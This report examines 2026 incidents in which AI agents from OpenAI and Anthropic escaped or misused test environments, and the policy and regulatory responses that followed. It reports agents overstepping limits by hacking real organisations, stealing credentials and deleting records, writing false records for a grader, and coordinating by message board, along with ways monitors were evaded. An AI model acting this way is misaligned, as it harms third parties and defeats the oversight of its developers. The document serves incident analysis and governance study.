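In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team treated this as a security incident, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. But the people leading the response did not understand the significance of what the team had seen in May. Tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. Knight Capital's staff had similarly overlooked warning emails before the market opened.

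The most important missing control was monitoring. OpenAI already used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in many training runs, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI had improved the monitor with this incident in mind and the older version might have taken longer.

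OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its later timeline dates the alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public announcement, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. These accounts are compatible with OpenAI's first statement, but that statement left out the most embarrassing detail, which was how late OpenAI noticed.

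### How independent was the investigation?

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 37-page account and the 91-page analysis by the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, both came out on 26 August. The investigators took no payment. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts, which is far more access than outsiders usually get after an AI company's mistake.

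The investigators still worked within limits that a financial auditor would find uncomfortable. OpenAI chose the period they examined, and the agreed questions did not cover the adequacy of its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published text, although the investigators said every important redaction was marked. They also could not run the model that had done most of the hacking.

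There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They acknowledged that they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did and why, but Hugging Face cannot learn from it whether OpenAI's controls are now strong enough.

OpenAI made large changes. It quarantined the main model and paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools in training or tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists tighter network restrictions, regular automated security tests and a centralised process for handling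 incidents.

For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A 30-minute limit would have been short enough to stop the Hugging Face attack, which took days, but much too long to save PocketOS. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems.

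All of them took place in a test environment built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies it did, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Nobody had checked the connection before the tests began.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used login details from that company to gain further access. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that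 the company was real.

Anthropic tried to notify the organisations on 27 July but could not immediately reach one of them. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

Later evidence weakened Anthropic's July account. The company had suggested that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had described the real internet as a simulation in their reasoning. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop, the most reassuring detail in July, may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when researchers reran the episode. According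 to the assessment, Opus 4.7 had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic had also missed an incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR agreed to investigate all four cases, with access to Anthropic's employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents, a broader remit than OpenAI had given it.

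Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes it made in August. Software now blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic paused the outside tests of unreleased models and asked every partner that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before each test.
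- Make sure that the task can be solved.
- Tell the model which systems are off limits.
- Monitor the model as it works, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic decides who gets early access to its models, so it can require these practices of early users, much as an insurer can require them of policyholders.

The choice of monitor matters too. Anthropic tested a kind that reads a model's reasoning afterwards and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. This result should concern OpenAI, whose response relies heavily on reading models' reasoning.

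Closing the internet connection would not have helped in every case. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026), published on 10 August, also mentions disclosures by Meta, but its main story is about a consumer using an agent outside any test. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that an Australian asked an agent called OpenClaw, which ran on a Claude model, to get him into a busy class, and it exploited a flaw in the gym's booking system. The agent had a goal and internet access, but no effective limit on how it pursued the goal.

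### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI's agent in Australia also had permission to use the internet, so its intrusion was not strictly a breakout. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that researchers had asked it to study public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI lacked two controls, a rule that stopped the agent when a website refused it access and a person watching while it worked.

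The portal held statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials. The government said in September that it also had no evidence of access to personal information but was still investigating.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of old runs. The company first told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September and called the situation "unacceptable".

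OpenAI apologised five days later. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company promised an Australian task force and credits from a $1 billion fund to help the government protect essential services. These measures may help Australia defend its systems, but they do not directly limit what an OpenAI agent may do on the internet.

The dates in the main cases, all in 2026, show where the time went:

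| Incident | Agent got in | Developer knew | Victim learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Detected it independently | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three | April to July | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | Before Anthropic published | After 31 August |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | Email on 10 September | 24 September |

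Anthropic told the first victims within three days of finding the incidents, even with a weekend in between. OpenAI took at least 29 days in the Medicare case, although it had just dealt with the Hugging Face incident and had good reason to have a procedure ready.

Even so, most of the Medicare delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, which went unnoticed for up to 55 days. The email came 29 days later. A 15-day deadline like California's would have brought it forward by about two weeks, but the agency would still have waited up to ten weeks. Live monitoring could have saved much more time than a reporting deadline.

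### Why the incident counts differ

Nobody has a reliable total of agent incidents, partly because the people counting them use different units. Anthropic counts seven test runs as four incidents, because four of the runs attacked the same company. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, combines the first three incidents into one item. The Hugging Face attack is one incident if you count events, five if you count the services on which agents misused accounts or systems, and about 700 if you count the agents that took part.

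Dates vary as well. The OECD entry is dated 1 September, though the intrusions took place between April and July, so a monthly chart based on entry dates would put them in the wrong months. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707, with five reports, so anyone counting reports instead of incidents would count it five times.

The bigger difference is in access to information. Public databases depend largely on published reports, so they miss incidents that companies keep private. METR has had more access to developers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies. Many of them may have been minor. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth.

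Until they do, a rising count of incidents is hard to interpret. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, and Anthropic found all four of its incidents, by searching old records in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 therefore reflects increased searching as well as more capable agents. Restatements of company accounts surged after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, perhaps also because people were looking harder for errors.

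### Are these defining scandals?

The Hugging Face incident meets two of the three conditions for a defining scandal. The public knows about it, and the blame fell on missing controls, some of which OpenAI listed as safeguards it had not applied. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The third condition is a later rule that cites the failure. That depends on governments, whose first responses included official investigations and the White House accord of September.

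The Hugging Face incident, though, has few victims for a scandal. Nobody died, nobody has put a large figure on the losses, and the private data taken was limited. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and argued that AI safety needs openness and collaboration. A public campaign is hard to build around a victim who is on good terms with the company responsible. Anthropic has not named the organisations that its models entered, so the public cannot hear from them.

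The Medicare breach did even less measurable damage, but it is closer to passing the test. Albanese said the lessons from it would inform the government's planned AI standards legislation, and The Queenslander reported that ministers were expected to require companies to report rogue agents. Information Age expects dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. If the bill's official papers cite the breach, the third condition will be met. But the government was already working on the legislation, so the breach would explain its timing and reporting rules better than its existence.

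A scandal may not need large losses to lead to controls. The foreign bribery affair of the 1970s produced a control law, although few Americans could have named anyone who had lost money in it. Every Australian knows Medicare, and the injured party is a government that can write laws. The government has said that it will pursue criminal charges if it can, but at the end of September it had not yet worked out who was legally responsible for what the agent did.

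## What companies and governments did after the incidents

On 29 September 2026, the day OpenAI apologised to Australia for the Medicare breach, executives of six AI companies met President Trump at the White House and promised to build controls over their own models. Hugging Face had announced its break-in 75 days earlier.

The document they signed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, takes its name from the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". It is two pages long, including one for signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. He also compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns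 day of accelerating ambition*).

The promises apply to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, so they don't cover a factory that uses a rented model to pay its invoices. Amazon, which makes the Kiro agent, did not sign them.

### Four layers of control

The accord calls for four layers of control at each company, all of which have counterparts in the rules for listed companies. It set no dates at first, but the companies and the government agreed on some on 3 December. The last column shows these dates as listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

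| Layer in the accord | Closest counterpart in company law | What the counterpart has and the accord lacks | First dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Accounting controls, compulsory since 1977 | A regulator that can sue | Plan for technical controls by 31 December; minimum internal standards by 31 January |
| Internal team that checks the controls | Management's yearly assessment under Section 404(a), and internal audit | A published conclusion | Team in place by 31 December |
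| External auditor or evaluator | Auditor's opinion under Section 404(b) | A common standard, a published opinion and inspections of the auditor | Auditor hired by 31 December |
| Independent committee of the board | Audit committee | Direct power to hire the auditor, and a channel for employees' complaints | "Aim" to meet by 31 January |

The internal controls have to track, both during training and after release, what a model can do and whether it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developer intended. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, which is close to what happened in the summer's breakouts. In one respect this goes further than the 1977 Act, which protects a company's own assets from misuse. Under the accord, companies should protect outsiders' computers from the companies' own software, and existing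 control rules mostly don't cover outsiders.

The internal team could have made a difference at OpenAI in July, when the company's monitor did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Comparing a list of all test runs with a list of the monitored ones would have revealed the gap in an afternoon.

That works only if the team is separate from the people who run the monitors. In the accord, the team checks whether controls and monitoring operate as intended, but the December commitment describes the team's job as monitoring model safety. This may be loose wording, but if a company takes it literally, the same people will run the monitors and judge them, without the segregation of duties that the accord's layers seem designed to provide.

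### An auditor without a standard

The promise to hire an outside auditor is the most demanding and the least defined. Accountants who audit a company's financial controls compare them with COSO's framework, but the six companies have not agreed on an equivalent for AI agents. Each company will write its own minimum standards, due a month after it hires its auditor. The SEC's 1988 proposal on control reports also lacked a shared framework. The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and develop common standards, so a shared framework may come later.

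Anyone can also call themselves an AI auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a cybersecurity assessment firm calls this sort of thing a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from being undercut. Both work for firms that sell this kind of assurance and would gain from rules that shut out cheaper rivals.

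They are still right that companies can have an incentive to choose a weaker audit. Suppose one firm charges $2 million to attack a company's test environment for two months, while another charges $100,000 to read its policies and interview six managers. Both would be external auditors under the accord. A company that wants a clean report has a good reason to hire the second, even though the first is the better choice for finding its weaknesses. Accountants had a similar problem before 2002, when audit firms reviewed one another.

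Company law deals with this partly by having the audit committee, rather than managers, choose the auditor. The accord's board committee receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the committees need to meet, so managers will probably choose the auditor unless a committee already exists. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

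The reports go to the committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them, so the board could keep a bad February report private without breaking any promise. No named executive has to certify the controls the way chief executives must certify accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

### Could anyone enforce it?

The accord has no penalties, but two existing laws might give it some force. Under one of them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a company that advertises an outside audit and never gets one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the government's work on the accord, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). A case seems unlikely for now, because he would have to bring it against companies whose promises his own administration presents as a success.

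California's SB 53 is a more practical route. If a company writes the four layers into its published safety policy, failing to carry them out violates state law. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise leaving them out. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also tiny for these companies. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding on the day of the accord, according to Basu.

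The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October, is the federal body responsible for the accord. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton knows the accounting version of this argument from running the SEC in 2020, when it exempted low-revenue companies from the auditor's opinion on controls.

The task force took its first action after an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force then told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

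They didn't say what they would do about a company that ignored them. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force commissioned a study of AI risks, including model control and accountability, from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

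The reporting system could be the most useful part of the response, since late disclosure was the worst feature of the Medicare and Hugging Face cases. If the reports stay secret, though, it would help the government more than the public. The voluntary review of new models that Trump ordered in June is a precedent for such secrecy. On 9 September a group of policy organisations asked him to publish the review's framework and objected to the confidential process in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

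### Congress

No federal statute had followed by early December, but Congress had several proposals. A House draft called the Great American AI Act came out in June, and the FRONTIER Act followed in July. Later proposals included a bill for an AI Safety Board, which failed to advance, and an outline for a rival SAFE AI Act.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a meaningful step but argued that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen and someone truly independent verifies the records. The Hugging Face case supports the point about records, because OpenAI erased its agents' earlier messages by repairing the service that held them.

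The administration did not want a statute. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord does state that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", but the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests he thought no further action was needed.

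The accord could help or hurt a future bill. Companies that have promised to hire outside auditors will find it awkward to argue that a law requiring them is unworkable, and three of the signatories are listed companies that already have audit committees and control reports. But a voluntary scheme also gives lawmakers a reason to wait, as voluntary control reports did for the SEC in 1980. Two months of inaction is too short to tell which is happening, particularly with congressional elections in the middle of it.

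### Did the companies have to report?

Fischer and Presta (2026) find in *AI Goes Off Script* that no U.S. federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout, and that no breakout so far has clearly met the definitions in state law.

This is because the state definitions focus on severe harm. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A regulator could try to argue that the false records made by OpenAI's agents qualify as this kind of deception, but the agents apparently meant the records for a grader, and nobody was hurt.

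Illinois's newer SB 315, like New York's RAISE Act, takes effect at the start of 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Both use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California, which settled it in 2025. Little of the Illinois reporting rule can therefore have come from the breakouts, whatever its supporters had in mind. Faster reporting would not have helped Hugging Face or Services Australia if the company could decide that there was nothing to report.

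Companies with no duty to report incidents disclosed them when it suited them. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. Fischer and Presta compare this to OpenAI's month-long delay in telling Australia. In both cases, the developer was not the victim and had no customer who would notice that it hadn't reported the incident.

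European law comes closer to covering the breakouts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office, although Fischer and Presta doubt that the AI Act required it to. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights or serious damage to property, and the attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidelines also include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

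### The European inquiries

Reports differ on how far the Commission has got. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, say the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) describes a milder step, saying that by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

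These accounts are consistent if the October step was a request for information, which journalists reasonably called an investigation, and formal proceedings had not begun by 4 December. The difference matters to the companies because the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A formal case would be hard to win. Besides the dispute over what counts as a serious incident, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests of this kind. OpenAI's lawyers will surely also point out that the attack on Hugging Face happened three weeks before the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models. If the Commission loses on any of these points, it will at least know exactly what to amend, which American regulators don't.

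Australia has responded most directly, perhaps because its own government was the victim. Its ministers want a law requiring companies to report rogue agents.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed another declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which goes beyond the four layers of the White House accord. But they promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Google and Meta signed only the accord, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and the United States and China did not sign the Call.

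### What outsiders found when they looked

The best available evidence on whether the companies' controls work comes from two October reviews by METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. OpenAI gave them deep access. They tested the system as it stood on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and found several ways an agent could avoid it. The system did not cover reinforcement learning runs when they began.

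OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) commits it to monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The August rule started at GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and both rules may well be in force. But a company that sets its own threshold can change it without outside approval.

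Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR reviewed the report, and its best guess was that this conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

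Anthropic had also withheld some examples from the public version. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The SEC's 2011 study of accounting controls provided similar evidence.

These reviews support the accord's use of an outside auditor and are evidence against relying on its internal team. People inside OpenAI knew the monitoring system and wanted it to work, yet outsiders who were asked to defeat it found ways around it in three weeks. The methods for the most demanding audits of AI systems are still being developed, so even a thorough auditor in 2027 may miss a lot. Both reviews happened because the companies agreed to them. Under the accord, a company could give its auditor much less access than METR had, and nobody outside would know.

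### The case for self-policing, and its limits

The accord's defenders can point to how quickly the companies acted. OpenAI and Anthropic had both tightened their controls by the end of August, when Congress would barely have held its first hearing. The British audit reforms show how long legislation can take.

There is also a good argument that nobody yet knows enough to write the rule. If Congress had passed a law in August requiring companies to read their models' reasoning, the law could have committed companies to the kind of monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The PCAOB made a similar mistake with its 2004 auditing standard, even though accountants had studied the subject for decades.

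Anthropic had no legal duty to search its old transcripts. Supporters could add that a company that expected to be prosecuted for each discovery might search less carefully. The SEC's 1979 proposal on control reports had the same problem.

But the companies' record before the incidents seriously weakens this defence. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent the same day. A control that depends on executives' judgment fails when the executives are in a hurry, and all six signatories are competing with one another.

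The accountants responded quickly to McKesson under the threat of SEC rules, so their response is a weak precedent for self-policing. Washington has given American AI companies the opposite message. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The limited pressure on the companies comes from Brussels, Canberra and a few American states, and from the memory of the summer's incidents.

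Companies policing themselves also did much better at repairing their systems than at reporting what had gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic know more than any regulator about how to stop an agent from leaving a test environment, and their fixes look sensible. But neither expertise nor speed explains OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government. Lawmakers could let the companies choose their own monitors and still require them to notify a victim within days and let an outside inspector see the logs. In early December, no American law clearly required either step after a breakout like the one at Hugging Face.

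## What the scandals that led to reform had in common

By early December 2026 the summer's breakouts had led to a voluntary accord but no American statute. The chance of a law depends partly on how often scandals lead to rules. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) provides the broadest evidence. It draws on newspapers, histories and legal records from 26 countries, and counts 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations between 1800 and 2015.

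An event counted as a scandal if people condemned it as wrong, it hurt outsiders such as shareholders, and newspapers covered it prominently. Only 888 of the scandals were about accounting in the strict sense, while others involved insider trading, bribery or theft. The researchers counted statutes as regulation, along with some professional standards and voluntary conventions.

### Do scandals predict rules?

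Hail and colleagues tested whether a country's recent scandals help predict new rules, beyond what its recent rules already predict, using about 4,000 pairs of a country and a year. Countries that have been making rules tend to make more, so a forecaster guessing at the end of 1994 whether Italy would adopt a new rule in 1995 would start with Italy's rules from the previous three years. Adding the scandals from those years would have improved the guess, because 1993 was Italy's worst year for scandals and two new rules followed in 1995. This comparison, called a Granger test, can show that scandals tend to come before rules, but not that they cause them.

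Scandals helped predict new rules, though not by much. In an earlier version of the study, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017), the chance of a new rule in an otherwise average year was 16 percent after three years without a scandal and 22 percent after three years with at least one scandal in each. Recent rule-making was a better predictor. The chance was 15 percent after three years without a new rule and 31 percent after three years with at least one in each.

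Even this modest link is fragile. In the strictest version of the test, which removes worldwide trends, it shrinks by about a third and is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. That version may be too strict, because scandals often strike many countries at once and the test discards what those countries have in common in those years. The result for accounting is harder to dismiss, because the link between accounting scandals and accounting rules disappears after controlling for national income and inflation.

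The link between scandals and new rules also depends on the period and the country. It is absent before 1946, appears after that, and disappears again from 1970 on. By then scandals were so common that they had little predictive value. Britain had only six years without one between 1970 and 2015, and Japan had eight. Scandals helped predict rules in emerging markets but not, on average, in developed ones, where nearly all the cases in this history took place.

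The test also counts rules that have nothing to do with the scandal they followed, such as a rule on valuing stock after a bribery scandal. This could make the link between scandals and rules look stronger or weaker than it is.

The study also found that rules predict later scandals. Three years with new rules raised the chance of a scandal by 12 percentage points, twice the effect that scandals had on the chance of new rules. Hail and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that regulation works, and suggest that companies may move their misconduct to areas the new rules don't cover. But they also accept a more favourable explanation, in which a rule makes tolerated conduct an offence and somebody then exposes it. Foreign bribery was widely seen as a cost of doing business before 1977, and the SEC brought more than 50 cases in the 20 years after the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which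 is a sign that the law was working.

### Anger that points in one direction

Even if the average scandal has a small effect, a few have a large one. In *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Lee (2026) start from the view that companies usually win fights over regulation because most voters aren't watching. A scandal makes many people angry about the same thing at once, which makes siding with the companies politically riskier.

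In their account, a scandal changes many minds only under two conditions. First, voters must not already hold a fixed view. They are least likely to hold one on technical subjects that they know they don't understand, and a scandal changes few minds on a subject where people already know what their party thinks. Second, voters must come to share one interpretation of what went wrong.

The two political scientists use the financial crisis of 2008 as their leading example because the crisis alone was not enough to bring reform. In April 2010 Senate Republicans were still blocking the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of American finance. On 27 April Senator Carl Levin questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs for eleven hours. According to Grossmann's (2026) interview with the political scientists, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Levin's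 staff had gone through some two million subpoenaed emails and found employees disparaging investments that the bank was selling to its own clients. Republican resistance collapsed within days, and the bill became law in July.

Culpepper and Lee say that Republicans simply didn't want to be seen defending Goldman Sachs, and that no one in Congress had changed their mind about the bill itself. Their earlier article, *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, shows that the hearings gave journalists one clear story about the bank and its chief executive. That story came from documents that Levin, like Pecora in 1933, had the power to demand.

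Timing mattered most in the European case. On 2 June 2013 the member of the European Parliament steering the EU's data protection bill complained that it had attracted more than 3,000 amendments, most from outside Europe. Four days later newspapers began publishing documents leaked by the American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden on how the US government obtained data from large technology companies. The Parliament passed the bill in March 2014 with ten votes against.

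The law fitted the scandal only loosely, since Snowden had exposed government spying and the law mainly regulates how companies and other organisations handle personal data. Similarly, a bribery scandal had led to an accounting rule. In the United States, the Obama administration had no privacy bill ready when the leaks appeared, and the accused agency was part of its own government. The bill it later proposed satisfied neither privacy campaigners nor technology companies, and it failed.

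Culpepper and Lee use ExxonMobil to explain why some scandals don't lead to reform. In 2015 the news site Inside Climate News reported that the oil company's scientists had accurately modelled global warming since the late 1970s, while the company stressed the uncertainty in public. The disclosure had no visible effect on American climate policy. In 2023 Culpepper and Lee surveyed 36,000 people in four countries and found that Americans held typical opinions on climate change but were unusually certain of them. In their experiments, reading about Exxon made Europeans and American Democrats want more climate regulation but mostly didn't change Republicans' views.

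The FTX collapse should have been more likely to prompt reform, because more than 70 percent of Americans surveyed said they knew little about cryptocurrency. But Democrats and Republicans heard different explanations of the collapse. A scandal can have more effect when the public knows little about the subject, but someone still has to explain what happened, and two competing explanations may cancel each other out.

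The experiments are the strongest part of this research. Culpepper and Lee have surveyed nearly 70,000 people over almost a decade, and those who read real news coverage of a scandal became more supportive of regulation in most countries and industries. Lee expected stories about individual victims to have a larger effect, but they added little. However, supporting regulation in a survey is easier than passing it, which can require politicians to give up campaign donations. Lee concedes that if researchers pooled every scandal, the effect on policy "might not be that big", which is close to what Hail and colleagues found.

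Prospect's reviewer adds that the book's best examples are at least ten years old, and that fragmented media may since have made it rarer for people to interpret a scandal the same way. California's 2018 privacy law, which followed the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data, is a somewhat newer success. But California lets voters pass laws themselves, so lobbyists had less power to block the privacy law.

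### The drug law that was already in Congress

Scholars often explain regulation with a simple story in which a tragedy angers the public and politicians respond. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin call this the tragedy narrative and examine it through the American Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938.

In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The manufacturer had dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) explains that the law at the time did not require safety tests before a drug went on sale. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about nine months after the deaths.

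But Congress had been considering a bill since 1933, and its committees had held hearings in 1933, 1934 and 1935. Food, drug and advertising companies had fought the bill throughout. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, credits women's organisations with sustaining it. Without their work, lawmakers in 1937 would have had to spend time drafting a bill, and the industry could have organised while the public forgot the scandal.

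The deaths probably shaped the content of the law as well as its timing. The Food and Drug Administration's official history, *Part II*, lists the main changes reformers wanted before the disaster, including standards for food, a ban on false claims for drugs, factory inspections and control of advertising. The list does not include safety testing before sale. The McKesson fraud, by contrast, added little to the content of the audit rules.

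The earlier food and drug law of 1906 has a similar history. Lee says in an interview with Simon, *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy*, that about 200 food safety bills had died in Congress before Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed the meatpacking industry. Lee concludes that public anger is not enough without people who have worked on a reform for years and can tell politicians what to pass.

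### Why reforms shrink

Laws passed after a scandal can be weakened later. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the usual pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A crisis produces strong legislation, public attention moves on, and the regulated industry then lobbies for exemptions and weak enforcement. The industry has the advantage because a few banks with a great deal at stake can organise much more easily than millions of investors who each have a little. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that a crisis interrupts this advantage because ambitious politicians gain from organising the public, but only until the anger fades.

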